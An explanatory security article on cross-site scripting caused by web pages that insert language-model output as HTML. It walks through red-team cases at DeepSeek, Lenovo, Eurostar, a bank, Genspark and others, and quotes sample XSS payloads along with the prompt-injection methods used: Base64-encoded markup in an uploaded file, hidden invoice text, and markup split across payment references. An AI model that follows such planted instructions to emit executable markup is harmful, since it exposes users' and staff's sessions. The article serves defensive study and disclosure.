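# Cross-Site Scripting through AI Output: Why HTML Written by a Model Is Unsafe in a Trusted Page

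## How text becomes code in a web page

Cross-site scripting (XSS) is an attack in which someone gets a website to run a script in another person's browser as if the script were the site's own. Security engineers have known about it since the end of the 1990s. It works because a web page mixes words for people to read with instructions for the browser in one stream of text. A site that carelessly copies a stranger's words into its pages may also copy instructions.

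Chatbots and AI agents are a new source of such text for websites. When a web application inserts a language model's answer into a page as HTML, the language of web pages, the browser treats it like the rest of the page. Most answers contain only sentences and formatting. But if an answer also contains a script, or one of several less obvious things with the same effect, that code can act with the permissions of whoever is signed in. The same is true of other model or agent output, including Markdown and data for another program, if it ends up in the page as HTML.

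### Parsing and the DOM

A web page reaches the browser as a string of characters. Some are plain text. Others form tags, which open with "<" and close with ">" and mark where an element, such as a paragraph or a picture, begins or ends. A tag can carry attributes, such as the address from which to fetch the picture. The browser's parser turns the string into a tree called the Document Object Model (DOM), in which elements can contain text and other elements. The browser then draws the DOM on the screen.

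JavaScript, the programming language that browsers run, can get into the tree in several ways. A `script` element holds a program or the address of one. An event handler attribute holds JavaScript that the browser runs when something happens to the element, such as a user clicking it or a picture failing to load. A link's address can begin with `javascript:`, followed by code that runs when the user clicks the link. Ordinary sites have used all of these for decades, so browsers cannot simply block them.

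The parser has no information about who wrote which characters. The CERT Coordination Center, a computer-security clearing house at Carnegie Mellon University, explained in *Understanding Malicious Content Mitigation for Web Developers* that the server generates text and markup together, and the browser interprets the mixture. If a page template contains the word "Hello" followed by a name that a visitor typed, the parser receives one string. A "<" in the name opens a tag just as a "<" from the site's developer would.

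Scripts can also change a page after it has loaded. A chat window, for example, uses a script that edits the DOM to add each new reply without reloading the page. Some ways of editing the DOM insert a string as text. Others parse it as HTML or run it as code, and programmers call these sinks. The most important sink here is `innerHTML`, a property that replaces an element's contents with the result of parsing a string as HTML. MDN, the standard reference for web developers, warns in *Element: innerHTML property* that this property is probably the most common route for XSS.

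### Origins, and what a script can do

When someone has a bank account, a mailbox and a hotel booking open in three tabs, the browser has to stop those pages from reading each other. It does this by giving every page an origin, the combination of scheme, host and port in its address. `https://hotel.example` and `http://hotel.example` are different origins because the scheme differs, and `https://chat.hotel.example` is a third because the host does. A script can read pages and stored data from its own origin, but the browser blocks it from reading those of other origins. Browsers restrict sending much less. A page can request an image from almost any server, and the image's address can include private data. Sending data to an attacker's server, by this or any other method, is called exfiltration.

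The browser gives a script the origin of the page it runs in, regardless of where the script's text came from. If an attacker's line of JavaScript gets into a page of `https://hotel.example`, the browser treats it as the hotel's own code. The page is trusted in the sense that its scripts can use the guest's session and data.

An attacker who can run a script in the page can often act as the signed-in guest. After sign-in, a site usually gives the browser a token, a long random string that stands in for the password on later requests. Some sites keep the token in the browser's local storage, where any script from the same origin can read it. An attacker who copies it can often use the account from another computer until the token expires. Other sites keep the token in a cookie with a flag that hides it from scripts, but the browser still attaches the cookie to requests that the injected script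 makes. The script can therefore call the site's interfaces as the guest, reading and cancelling bookings, for as long as the tab stays open. It can also redraw the page to show a false sign-in form, which is hard to tell from a real one because it appears under the hotel's real address.

CERT described much of this in its advisory *Malicious HTML Tags Embedded in Client Web Requests* (2000). An injected script could read what the user had entered in a form and send it elsewhere, or post data to another page of the same site without the user noticing. Encryption didn't prevent this, because an encrypted connection carries the malicious code along with the rest of the page, without any warning. CERT also pointed out that markup can do damage even if it contains no script. For example, a form tag in the right place can change how an existing form handles what people type into it.

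### One reply, inserted twice

Suppose the hotel's booking site has a chat window and a language model writes the answers. A signed-in guest asks about breakfast, and for some reason the reply comes back like this:

```html
Breakfast runs from 7 to 10.
<script>alert(1)</script>
<img src='x' onerror='alert(1)'>
```

The instruction `alert(1)` opens a small box showing the digit 1. Testers like it because it is harmless and easy to notice. If it runs, other JavaScript would have run in the same place.

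The developer of the chat window has an empty element called `box` and needs one line of code to put the reply into it. One candidate is:

```js
box.textContent = reply;
```

Here the browser empties the element and adds a single piece of text, without calling the parser at all. The guest reads the sentence about breakfast and then the two tags, spelled out character by character. It looks untidy and nothing happens. MDN recommends `textContent` wherever the content should be plain text. The other candidate differs by one word:

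```js
box.innerHTML = reply;
```

The parser then adds a piece of text, a script element and an image element to the DOM. According to WHATWG's *Dynamic markup insertion*, a chapter of the HTML Standard that browser makers follow, setting `innerHTML` does not by default remove scripts or event handlers from the string. Even so, the guest sees only one alert box instead of two.

The script element is present in the page but does not run, because `innerHTML` has its string parsed with script execution turned off. According to WHATWG's *Scripting*, script elements inserted through an older function, `document.write`, usually do run. `innerHTML` has one recent exception. A site can use a browser feature called Trusted Types to define its own function for checking strings before they reach a sink, and the site can deliberately use that function to turn script execution back on.

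The rule covers only script elements, so it doesn't stop the image's code from running. The browser requests the image's address, "x", from the hotel's server. There is no picture at that address, so loading fails. The failure triggers an error event on the image element, and the browser runs the JavaScript in its `onerror` attribute. The box appears without the guest clicking anything, and the code that opened it ran in the hotel's origin.

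Browsers don't run script elements inserted through `innerHTML`, so a developer who tests the chat window with one will see no alert box and may wrongly conclude that `innerHTML` is safe. The developer may also write a filter that deletes only script elements, which leaves in place any other markup that can run code.

Escaping is the classic remedy. Before the reply goes into the page, a short function replaces each character that has a meaning in HTML with a code for that character:

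```html
Breakfast runs from 7 to 10.
&lt;script&gt;alert(1)&lt;/script&gt;
&lt;img src=&#39;x&#39; onerror=&#39;alert(1)&#39;&gt;
```

If the page assigns this string to `innerHTML`, the parser reads `&lt;` as a literal "<" rather than the start of a tag. It creates no script element or image, and the guest sees the same untidy text that `textContent` produced. The codes above suit text between tags and ordinary quoted attributes. However, they do not make a string safe inside a script, or in a link whose address begins with "javascript:", because such an address needs none of the replaced characters.

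Escaping also stops the browser from rendering harmless formatting, which is why chat windows so often use `innerHTML`. If the model's reply has a bold heading and a list of room prices, the guest sees the tags as text. Where the page's own markup is fixed and only a value varies, a developer can keep the formatting and still insert the value safely. In the example in John Kavanagh's developer's guide, *Safe DOM Insertion and Sanitisation*, the script creates the bold element itself and then adds the visitor's name as text, so an image tag in the name appears on the screen as characters. This does not work for a model that chooses its own formatting, so many developers use a sanitiser, a program that parses HTML and removes every element and attribute not on an approved list.

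### Three forms of the attack

Microsoft's engineers found the problem in late 1999, and CERT published its advisory jointly with four US government bodies on February 2, 2000. CERT described two forms of the attack. In the first, called stored XSS, an attacker posts a message containing a script to a discussion board. The server saves the message and sends it to everyone who opens the thread, and each reader's browser runs the script. Board operators had guarded against this for some time, because they knew that their users wrote to each other and that some were hostile.

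Sites had overlooked the second way, called reflected XSS. Many pages repeat part of a request back to the person who made it, as when a search page displays the search term. An attacker can write a link to such a page with a script in place of the term. When a user follows the link, the server copies the script into its response, and the script runs in that user's browser. Users thus pass along text they did not write, often without knowing it. CERT thought developers had missed this because it seemed pointless to guard against people who attack themselves. The name "cross-site" also comes from this period, because one site was injecting code into the pages of another.

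Nobody had reported a real attack to CERT yet, and not everyone took the warning seriously. The next day, a subscriber with the handle Shockro forwarded the advisory to Bugtraq, a mailing list on software flaws, and asked whether the problem was more than an annoyance.

*DOM Based Cross Site Scripting or XSS of the Third Kind* (Klein, 2005) added a third form, DOM-based XSS, in which the malicious text does not have to pass through the server. For five years people had sorted XSS into the first two forms, and both definitions assumed that the text travels to the server and comes back inside a page. Klein's example is a welcome page that never changes on the server. It includes a script, written by the site's own developer, that takes the visitor's name from the page's address and writes it into the page with `document.write`. An attacker who controls the address can therefore make the script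 write malicious text into the page. If the attacker puts that text after a "#" in the address, the browser does not send it to the server. The server delivers a page without the malicious text, its logs show an ordinary visit, and the XSS happens entirely in the browser.

Klein claimed no credit for the attacks, some of which others had already demonstrated publicly. Klein's contribution was to recognise that escaping on the server does not protect against text that the server never puts into a page, and that a scanner searching the server's responses for injected code will report the site as safe. The text must be checked in the browser-side code, next to the sink, and Klein listed writing to `innerHTML` among the operations that need this check.

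The hotel chatbot does not fit neatly into any of the three forms. The site's own script writes the reply into the DOM through a sink, as in Klein's welcome page. But the reply comes from the server as data, and if the site saves conversations and displays them again later, this is also stored XSS. Whether the faulty code is on the server or in the browser is a separate question from whether the malicious text persists. For chat windows, the fault is very often in the browser. A team whose server templates escape everything correctly can still have the problem, because the reply bypasses the templates.

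An attack in October 2005, three months after Klein's paper, answered Shockro's question. Samy Kamkar, then 19, put a script into his own profile on the social network MySpace. When a signed-in user viewed the profile, the script sent Kamkar a friend request from that user without their knowledge. It also added the line "but most of all, samy is my hero" and a copy of itself to the user's own profile, where it spread to other visitors. In under a day it had reached more than a million profiles, and MySpace took the site offline to clean up. MySpace had been filtering profiles for script elements and event handlers, but Kamkar had found that some browsers of the time would still run JavaScript placed in the page's styling. The worm didn't need to steal passwords because it used the site's interfaces as the signed-in user.

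Twenty years on, XSS still ranks first in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), the latest edition of the best-known ranking of software flaws, as it did in the previous edition. MITRE, an American non-profit, compiled the list from 39,080 vulnerability records, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed*. The score combines how often a weakness turns up with how severe it tends to be. XSS scores 60.38 points and SQL injection, in second place, 28.72, according to @IT's Japanese report *「認可の欠落」が4位に急浮上* (2026). MITRE also counts how many of the flaws appear in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. XSS has 7 there, against 20 for operating-system command injection, which ranks ninth overall, so XSS seems to lead mainly because it is so common.

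Cross-site scripting is still common even though it can be fixed. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reviewed vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025 and attributed the persistence of old weaknesses like this one more to organisational culture and development workflows than to technical difficulty, according to SC Media's *CISA urges software vendors to adopt secure by design practices*.

### Terms from AI applications and browser isolation

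Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker may type it into the chat or hide it in something the model will read later, such as a hotel review or an email. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of web security and language models, lists it separately from improper output handling, which is the unsafe interpretation of what a model returns. The distinction is useful because either can occur without the other. In the hotel's case, a prompt injection could have put the image tag in the reply, but the tag's code ran because the page inserted the reply with `innerHTML`. A guest who asks the chatbot for an example of an HTML error handler may get a correct answer that sets off the alert without any prompt injection.

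Markdown is a notation for formatting text. For example, two asterisks on either side of a word make it bold. Language models use it very often. A chat window converts it to HTML with a program called a renderer, then usually inserts the result into the page through `innerHTML`. Markdown can include raw HTML, which some renderers let through and others don't. Markdown also has its own notation for images, so even a reply with no HTML can make the browser contact another server to load an image.

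A site can send a Content Security Policy (CSP) with a page to list the sources from which the page may load scripts, images and other resources. A strict policy also blocks event handlers written into the HTML, so when the hotel's image failed to load, no box would open. A policy can also require Trusted Types, which, as MDN explains, makes the browser reject unchecked strings assigned to `innerHTML`.

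An iframe is an element that displays one page inside another. If the iframe has the `sandbox` attribute, the browser by default prevents the inner page from running scripts or submitting forms, and gives it an origin that matches no other. The developer can lift these restrictions one by one. A site can display a model's HTML in a sandboxed iframe to keep it separate from the trusted page.

Pages of different origins sometimes need to exchange data, for example when a preview in an iframe has to send its height to the page around it. The browser function `postMessage` lets one page send a message to another, and the browser attaches the sender's origin so that the receiving script can check it. Developers are responsible for writing that check and for what their script does with the contents. *A Tale of the Weaknesses of Current Client-Side XSS Filtering*, a paper from the Black Hat security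 conference, lists such messages among the sources of untrusted data behind DOM-based XSS, along with the page's address and the browser's storage.

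## DeepSeek's chat page: model output run as script

In November 2024 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released a preview of a reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1-Lite. The security researcher Johann Rehberger tried a favourite test on its chat page, asking the model to print the "XSS cheat sheet", a well-known collection of strings for finding cross-site scripting, as a bullet list containing only the strings. The page ran at least one of the strings as code, where a safe page would have displayed them all as text. Rehberger recounted in *DeepSeek AI*, on the blog Embrace The Red, that this revealed an XSS flaw without anyone typing markup.

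So far Rehberger could attack only his own account. To attack another user, an attacker had to get text to the model during that user's session. DeepSeek let users upload documents for analysis, so an attacker could put the text in a document that the user might upload.

Rehberger next looked for data worth stealing. Using the browser's developer tools, he found that a single value, `userToken`, was enough to take over a session. The site kept it in local storage, where an injected script could read it.

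The attack used an iframe whose address began with `javascript:`. When the browser loads such an iframe, it runs the code in the address without a click and gives it the origin of the surrounding page. Rehberger's code only displayed the token and the page's cookies in an alert box, but he remarked that it would be easy to add a step that sent them to another server.

Web application firewalls, which inspect requests to a site and block suspicious ones, often catch obvious attack strings, and many models refuse to repeat them. Rehberger therefore encoded the markup in Base64, which represents any data with letters, digits and a few other symbols. The tag that starts bold text, for example, becomes `PGI+`. He saved the encoded string in a file called `einstein.txt`, with an instruction to decode it and write only the result, without small talk or code blocks. He ruled out code blocks because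 a chat page normally shows their contents as text. When he uploaded the file, the model replied with the decoded iframe, the page ran it, and the token appeared on the screen.

Rehberger found no dedicated channel for security reports, so he used the app's "Contact Us" function. DeepSeek fixed the flaw a day later. Rehberger's post doesn't give the date of the fix or explain what the company changed. *New AI Reasoning Model Raises Security Concerns* (2024), which appears to summarize the post, was online by November 30, so the fix probably dates from that month. By December 9, Vumetric's *Researchers Uncover Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities in DeepSeek and Claude AI* (2024) listed the flaw as patched.

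### From the attacker's file to the sink

The attack resembles Klein's DOM-based XSS, in which a site's own script copies a name from the page's address into the page. The path through DeepSeek is longer, and the markup appears much later in the process.

| | Klein's welcome page | DeepSeek's chat page |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's text | Markup in the page's address | An encoded string and an instruction in a text file |
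| Victim's action | Follows a link | Uploads the file |
| Processing | The site's script copies the name out of the address | The application puts the file into the prompt, the model decodes the string, and the page prepares the reply for display |
| Sink | `document.write` | The code that inserts the reply as HTML |
| First appearance of the markup | In the attacker's link | In the model's reply |

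On both Klein's page and DeepSeek's, the victim passes along text that somebody else wrote, the site's own code puts the result into a sink, and the browser runs it with the site's origin. An engineer investigating Klein's page can search the address for the malicious characters found in the sink. The same search fails for DeepSeek because the characters that reached the sink appear nowhere in the file, so the engineer would have to know what the model did with the file.

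### Why a filter on the input misses the markup

Many sites try to stop XSS with a filter that searches incoming text for signs of an attack, such as a script tag or an event handler, and rejects or changes what it finds. This may work against ordinary reflected XSS, where the page contains roughly the same text that was submitted.

The encoded string in `einstein.txt` contains no `javascript:` and none of the characters that escaping replaces, such as angle brackets and quotation marks, so escaping it before the model reads it would change nothing. A defender could make the filter decode Base64, but the attacker could then switch to another code, or invent one and explain it in the same file. To catch every such string, the filter would have to undo every transformation that the model can perform.

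Decoding is only one such transformation. On the hotel's booking site, a review could describe a tag in French, character by character, and ask for the result in HTML. Two reviews could each contain a harmless half of a tag, which the model joins when it summarises them. Rehberger's original question about the cheat sheet needed no transformation, because the model knew the strings from its training. A filter strict enough to block that question would also block it when a student of web security asked.

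Databases have the same problem. Spiros Tsigkopoulos and Christoforos Ntantogian cite an earlier study in which a chatbot writes database queries in SQL. A user can ask it in plain English to dump the contents of the users table, and the model writes the SQL even though the request contains none.

A few months before the DeepSeek case, MITRE warned that developers may rely heavily on input filtering and on the model's training to behave well, and may overestimate both. The warning appears in MITRE's catalogue entry on unchecked AI output, which CVE Find's *Détail du CWE-1426* (2024) reproduces with a date of July 16, 2024.

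Checking the model's reply is more promising, because the decoded markup exists by then. However, the reply usually still has to be converted from Markdown to HTML. *Hacking AI with Markdown*, an undated report by the testing group N45HT, describes another flaw in DeepSeek's chat, in which a Markdown link ran JavaScript when the user clicked it. Searching the reply for HTML tags would not have caught this, because a Markdown link contains none until the renderer creates the link element. DeepSeek fixed the flaw by adding sanitisation to its rendering process. For HTML, it is safest to check after rendering, directly before the sink.

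### The model as carrier

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, call this family LLM-mediated web attacks. An attacker's input passes through an application that contains a language model and then reaches a traditional sink. They describe eight variants, each named after the older attack it leads to. Five are based on documented cases, including the DeepSeek case for XSS, and they constructed the other three by analogy.

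Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's main conclusion is that the model usually does not create the flaw. It carries the attacker's influence to a component that was already unsafe because it trusts what it receives. The DeepSeek case fits this well, because if the page had inserted the same reply through `textContent`, the user would have seen a line of odd characters. They reached this conclusion by comparing cases, though, and tested only one variant experimentally, in which the model makes a server fetch addresses for the attacker.

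They class the DeepSeek attack as reflected XSS because the response to the attacker's text goes straight into the chat window. If an application saved the reply in a ticket or chat history and later showed it to another user, they would call it stored XSS. They mention DOM-based XSS in only one sentence, noting that it may arise when a script in the browser inserts the reply unsafely.

That sentence may describe DeepSeek better than their own label, "reflected XSS", does. Chat pages generally use a script in the browser to add replies, though Rehberger's post does not identify the code at fault. The label matters because an engineer who hears "reflected XSS" will probably examine the pages that the server generates, and for a chat window those may be safe.

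### The OWASP and CWE entries

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit whose lists of common risks many companies use as a checklist. It calls mistakes like DeepSeek's improper output handling, which *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines as insufficient validation and cleaning of a model's output before another component receives it. This can cause XSS if the output goes to a browser. If it goes to a command line, the attacker may be able to run programs on the server.

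OWASP advises developers to treat the model like any other user and to encode its output for where it will be used. HTML escaping is right for text on a web page but not for text in a database query. OWASP also recommends a strict Content Security Policy as an added defense.

One of OWASP's example scenarios closely resembles the DeepSeek case. An application displays a model's text without sanitising it, an attacker's prompt makes the model return JavaScript, and a victim's browser runs the code. OWASP blames insufficient validation of prompts, but the missing sanitisation of the output is a better explanation, because `einstein.txt` could easily pass a check on the prompt.

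OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list on August 3, 2026, which ranks improper output handling tenth, as LLM10:2026. The entry was second in 2023 and fifth in 2025, according to a comparison by Respan (2026), a company that sells tools for testing AI agents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the entry now also covers command-line windows that interpret control codes in a model's output, and chat windows that automatically load outside resources mentioned in a reply, which can leak data.

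Invicti, a vendor of web security scanners, thinks the problem fell to last place because other risks became more urgent, not because it is fading. The ranking is also largely a matter of opinion. A vote among practitioners counts for three quarters of it, and a collection of 7,714 incidents, of which OWASP could classify 6,639, counts for the rest. Professional testers do find such vulnerabilities. The security company Quarkslab described an exercise in which its team started from an ordinary account and took over an administrator's, first exploiting an application that trusted its model's output.

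MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) gives each type of software flaw a number, and XSS has long been CWE-79. Three newer entries concern generative AI:

- MITRE's *CWE-1426*, Improper Validation of Generative AI Output, applies when a product uses an AI component that it cannot directly control and does not sufficiently check the output against its own security, content or privacy rules.
- MITRE's *CWE-1427*, Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting, is the entry for prompt injection. It applies when a product builds prompts from outside data in such a way that the model fails to distinguish a user's input from the developer's directives.
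- MITRE's *CWE-1434* concerns insecure settings for the parameters with which a model generates its output. It has no direct bearing on the DeepSeek case.

MITRE discourages the use of CWE-1426 for real vulnerabilities, at least as of version 4.17 of the catalogue, although the number seems to fit DeepSeek's flaw. The vulnerability database GCVE still has at least one entry with this number, for a flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code. An analyst would more likely file DeepSeek's flaw under CWE-79, perhaps with CWE-1427 for the injected instruction. If that is common practice, many XSS flaws in chat pages are recorded as ordinary XSS, and a count of AI incidents drawn from vulnerability databases could easily miss them.

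### No escaping inside a prompt

Singh and colleagues compared prompt injection with older web attacks in a survey of 105 studies. They found the same basic mistake in both, which is that a program treats text from an untrusted source as something to act on. That program is a browser or a database in older attacks and the model in prompt injection. Improper output handling also resembles older flaws, because one component uses whatever another component returns without checking that it is safe.

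Traditional injection depends on syntax, such as a "<" in the right place, whereas prompt injection depends on what the text means in its context. Singh and colleagues also point out that a traditional attacker supplies the harmful code directly, while a model may generate it during the attack.

The survey's table lists CWE-79 under prompt injection and assigns improper output handling to CWE-116, a broader entry about encoding and escaping. Yet the survey's example of improper output handling is an XSS attack through a bank's chatbot. For a page like DeepSeek's, CWE-79 belongs under improper output handling, because the browser runs the code when the page displays the model's output.

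Whether an old remedy still works depends on whether the problem is one of syntax or meaning. HTML has a fixed grammar, so escaping works the same way whoever wrote the text and whatever it says. Databases have a similar protection, the parameterised query, where the program sends the command and the values separately so that a value cannot become part of the command. Both methods are exact, and a developer can rely on them without knowing anything about the attacker.

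In a prompt, the developer's instructions, the user's question and the uploaded file all reach the model as one sequence of text. According to Respan, OWASP acknowledges in its 2026 edition that prompts have no clean equivalent of a parameterised query. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that every countermeasure makes prompt injection less likely, but none eliminates the risk.

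Researchers have tried to make models separate instructions from other text. Singh and colleagues describe StruQ, which puts the developer's instructions and the user's content in separate parts of a structured prompt, and spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can treat it differently. They consider such methods promising, but both rely on the model having learned to respect the boundary, whereas an HTML parser follows a fixed rule.

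Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian illustrated this weakness with a concert-ticket site whose assistant could fetch web addresses. They tested it with seven models. In the stricter version, the prompt listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others, which stopped every direct attempt to make the assistant fetch an internal page. They then planted a concert review that falsely said an address had been added to the list. When an ordinary user asked about the concert, Llama 3.3 70B fetched the internal page and repeated its contents in all ten trials, although the other six models did not.

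With the looser prompt, a planted review had misled the same model in six out of ten trials. The increase may mean little, because all ten trials were in a single conversation and earlier answers could have influenced later ones. Still, the result shows that a list of rules in a prompt is not a dependable barrier. A few lines of ordinary code could have compared each address with the same list before fetching it, and the text of a review could not have changed that check. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend checks of this kind as the most important protection, because they do not depend on the model's compliance. For XSS, that means escaping or sanitising the output before the page displays it.

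The sink is also the first place where it is certain what protection the output needs, because the same reply might go into a web page, an email or a database query, and each has its own special characters. Singh and colleagues think it is still hard to ensure that software always interprets a model's output safely, because models are probabilistic. This is a real difficulty when the output is supposed to trigger actions, but a page that only has to display an answer as text can use `textContent`, which works the same way for every possible reply.

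A safe sink would have stopped the script in Rehberger's demonstration, but not the prompt injection. The model would still have followed the instruction in the file and printed the decoded markup, which the page would have shown as harmless text. An attacker could use the same kind of file to make the model write, in plain sentences that escaping would leave unchanged, that the user's session has expired and that they should sign in again at a certain address.

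## Lenovo's support chatbot: one user's output in another user's browser

An attacker using DeepSeek's chat page had to get the victim to upload a file. On Lenovo's website in 2025, an attacker could instead type the prompt into their own chat with the customer-service bot, Lena, and then ask for a human. When a support agent opened the conversation to take over, the agent's browser would run code from the chatbot's earlier reply.

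### One prompt, two browsers

Lena used OpenAI's GPT-4. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025), from the researchers who found the flaw, describes a single prompt of about 400 characters. The prompt opened with an ordinary question about a laptop's specifications. It then told the chatbot to answer in HTML, JSON (a format for passing data between programs) and plain text, in the order that Lenovo's server expected. The third part gave the HTML to write, which was for an image that would fail to load. The hotel's image in the first section also failed to load, but this one's error handler sent the page's cookies to an attacker's server. The prompt ended by insisting that the customer needed to see the image to make a decision.

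In Cybernews's account of the attack, a browser executes the code in the chatbot's reply, although Cybernews also wrote that the web server would. The server saved the reply in the conversation history and sent it again whenever someone opened the conversation. The code first ran in the attacker's own browser, which exposed only the attacker's cookies. After the chat was transferred to a human agent, the agent's browser loaded the same history, the image again failed to load, and the code sent the agent's cookies to the attacker's server.

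This is stored XSS, with the code saved in the chat history instead of in the discussion board's messages. Testers often call this variant blind XSS, because the attacker never sees the page in which the code runs. Both browsers received the same reply, but in the second, its code ran with the session of an employee who handles many customers' chats.

The researchers showed that the model would write the HTML and that opening the conversation sent out session cookies. They wrote that an attacker gets the agent's cookies once the chat reaches an agent, but they did not describe logging in with any. They said an attacker could enter the support system as the agent without a password, read other customers' chats, record keystrokes and show agents a false update notice. An injected script or a stolen session can ordinarily do all of this. Cybernews also suggested that an attacker might run system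 commands, install backdoors and move on to other computers in the network. The researchers did not attempt any of this, and it is much less certain, because a script in a web page cannot normally run commands on the computer or the server. An attacker would need a second flaw, or an agent who installs the fake update.

The theft worked because Lenovo had not hidden the cookies from scripts. Hiding them would have stopped an attacker from copying the support agent's session, but the attacker could still have used the session through the script while the conversation stayed open.

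According to ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo’s customer service AI chatbot*, the researchers found and reported the flaw on July 22, 2025. Lenovo acknowledged the report on August 6 and had mitigated the flaw by August 18. In a statement printed in Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* (2025), Lenovo thanked the researchers and mentioned "corrective actions" without naming them. So it is unclear whether the company fixed the customer's chat window, the agents' console or both, and what it did about conversations already in the history.

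### The objection that users attack only themselves

People often respond to reports of XSS in chatbots by saying that the attacker has hacked nobody else. If a user gets a chatbot to print a script, it runs in that user's own browser and session. They gain nothing, because they could have run the same JavaScript from the browser's developer tools. Testers call this self-XSS. Developers once dismissed reflected XSS for the same reason, but they were wrong because an attacker could put the script in a link and send it to someone else. A prompt typed into a chat window, however, may never reach another user.

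The objection has merit in the case of Eurostar's chatbot. Ross Donald of the security company Pen Test Partners tested it under the train operator's programme for reporting flaws, according to *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025). Eurostar had instructed the model to answer in HTML so that it could link to help articles, and the chat window displayed the HTML without sanitising it. A separate check was supposed to stop unwanted prompts, but the browser sent the whole conversation with every message and the server checked only the newest message. Donald could therefore rewrite an earlier message to contain the real instructions and send a harmless one last. The model then returned whatever HTML Donald wanted, and the code ran in Donald's own chat window.

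Donald also found that the server accepted conversation identifiers such as "1" or "hello" when it should have required long random ones. Donald considered this a clear way to replay one user's markup in another user's chat, but did not test the full attack.

mldangelo, an engineer who works on Promptfoo, a tool for testing language models, objected that most of this was not a vulnerability at all. On this view, a vulnerability lets someone cross a security boundary and do demonstrable harm, and Donald had shown neither. Companies that pay for reports of flaws often take the same position. HackerOne, a platform through which they do so, excludes self-XSS unless it affects other accounts. mldangelo accepted that the unsanitised HTML was a real bug, though a minor one. It would become serious if support agents saw the transcripts, if users shared conversations, or if a saved reply ran in someone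 else's session. The replay that Donald feared would require the server to store conversations and return them to anyone who supplied the right identifier, which nobody had confirmed.

Eurostar said in its defence that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that customer data was safe behind a login, according to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*. That describes the model's access, but an injected script's access also depends on whether customers sign in on the same origin as the chat.

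The published evidence supports mldangelo's view of the severity. But the severity depends on what the rest of the application does with conversations, which a company can change without touching the chat window. If Eurostar had later let its staff take over chats, as Lenovo did, code in the same unsanitised reply could have run in an employee's browser. Donald first reported the problems on June 11, 2025, and Eurostar had fixed them by the time the findings came out in December.

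A bank raised the same objection in July 2026. Its business customers could use an AI assistant to search transactions and add payees. Researchers at Positive Security, who were customers, got the assistant's page to run a script within two minutes. The bank at first classed the flaw as "scoped only to your user", according to Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026). The researchers had already shown that it could affect other users by putting the markup where a victim's own assistant would read it. They hid one copy as white text on a white background in an invoice that a customer might upload for payment.

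Positive Security split another copy between the reference lines of two one-cent bank transfers. Payment references cannot contain angle brackets, so the researchers used abbreviations, which the model turned back into markup. A customer who asked the assistant to list the month's transactions could then trigger the script. The video of this second attack is slightly weaker evidence, because the researchers repeated some of the instructions in the customer's prompt to avoid sending more test payments through a live banking system. The bank fixed the flaw two days after the report. Drupal (2025), whose software runs many websites, had patched a similar flaw in its AI module in December. In that case, the attacker's instructions could be in content that other users had posted.

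In these attacks, as in DeepSeek's case, the attacker's text enters the victim's session and the model writes the markup there. The objection also fails if the attacker stays in their own session and only the model's reply reaches someone else.

### How a saved reply reaches someone else

Lenovo, the AI service Genspark and the client whose system Quarkslab tested each delivered saved replies to other people by a different route.

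| | Lenovo | Genspark | Quarkslab's client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Staff console | Shared link | Missing ownership check |
| Author of the prompt | A customer in the support chat | A user of the AI chat | A user with an ordinary account |
| Place of storage | Conversation history on Lenovo's server | The saved conversation | A conversation with a predictable address |
| Person who opens it | A support agent | Anyone with the link | A doctor, support agent or administrator |
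| Rights of the script | The agent's session in the support system | The visitor's Genspark session, if there is one | The victim's session, up to control of the whole platform |

Staff consoles are attractive targets because staff read strangers' messages as part of their job, so an attacker doesn't need to lure them. The forum software Discourse had a similar flaw in the queue where moderators review flagged posts. According to *CVE-2026-27740* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, the queue displayed a model's raw output through `htmlSafe`, a function that marks a string as needing no escaping. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the model return a script, which ran when a moderator or administrator viewed the post.

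Exploiting Genspark's flaw required someone to open a link to a conversation, but such links look harmless, and users of ChatGPT and similar services often share them. In *Wormable Stored XSS in Genspark AI Chat*, vuvannam12082005, who found the flaw, described asking the chat to repeat a line of HTML exactly, without a code block. Genspark lets users choose the model, and Gemini 3 Pro complied, while the finder reported that models such as Claude were less likely to. The code ran when the reply appeared and again after the page reloaded, which showed that Genspark had stored it.

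The finder then opened the conversation's share link in a private browser window, and the code ran there too. A private window has none of the user's existing cookies, so the test approximated a stranger opening the link. Opening it while signed in to Genspark would have put the visitor's session at risk. Visitors who weren't signed in could still have seen a fake sign-in form, which the finder also built, at Genspark's real address.

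vuvannam12082005 called the flaw wormable because the code runs for everyone who opens the link. The Samy worm on MySpace went further and copied itself into each visitor's profile. To do the same on Genspark, a script would have had to start a conversation in the visitor's account, get the model to print the markup again, create a new link and send it to more people. A script with the visitor's session could probably have managed this, but the finder did not demonstrate it. The model would also have been an obstacle that Samy Kamkar never faced, since it might refuse the request or change a character. The finder discovered the flaw on December 15, 2025, and Genspark fixed it by the end of the month.

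According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-51859* (2025), an attacker on Chaindesk, a service for building chatbots, could create a chatbot whose standing instructions told the model to put scripts in its replies. The code ran for anyone who talked to that chatbot, even if their question was innocent, and for anyone who opened a direct link to an affected conversation. The attacker did not need to take part in the conversation.

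The client's system in Quarkslab's exercise had no share button. The testers had attacked the live system, but for confidentiality they demonstrated the flaws in a replica, an invented medical assistant with patients and doctors. They first made the model return an iframe with a `javascript:` address, as Rehberger had done with DeepSeek. The script ran only in their own conversation, where it could read their session token from an unprotected cookie. This was self-XSS, and they could not yet use it against another user.

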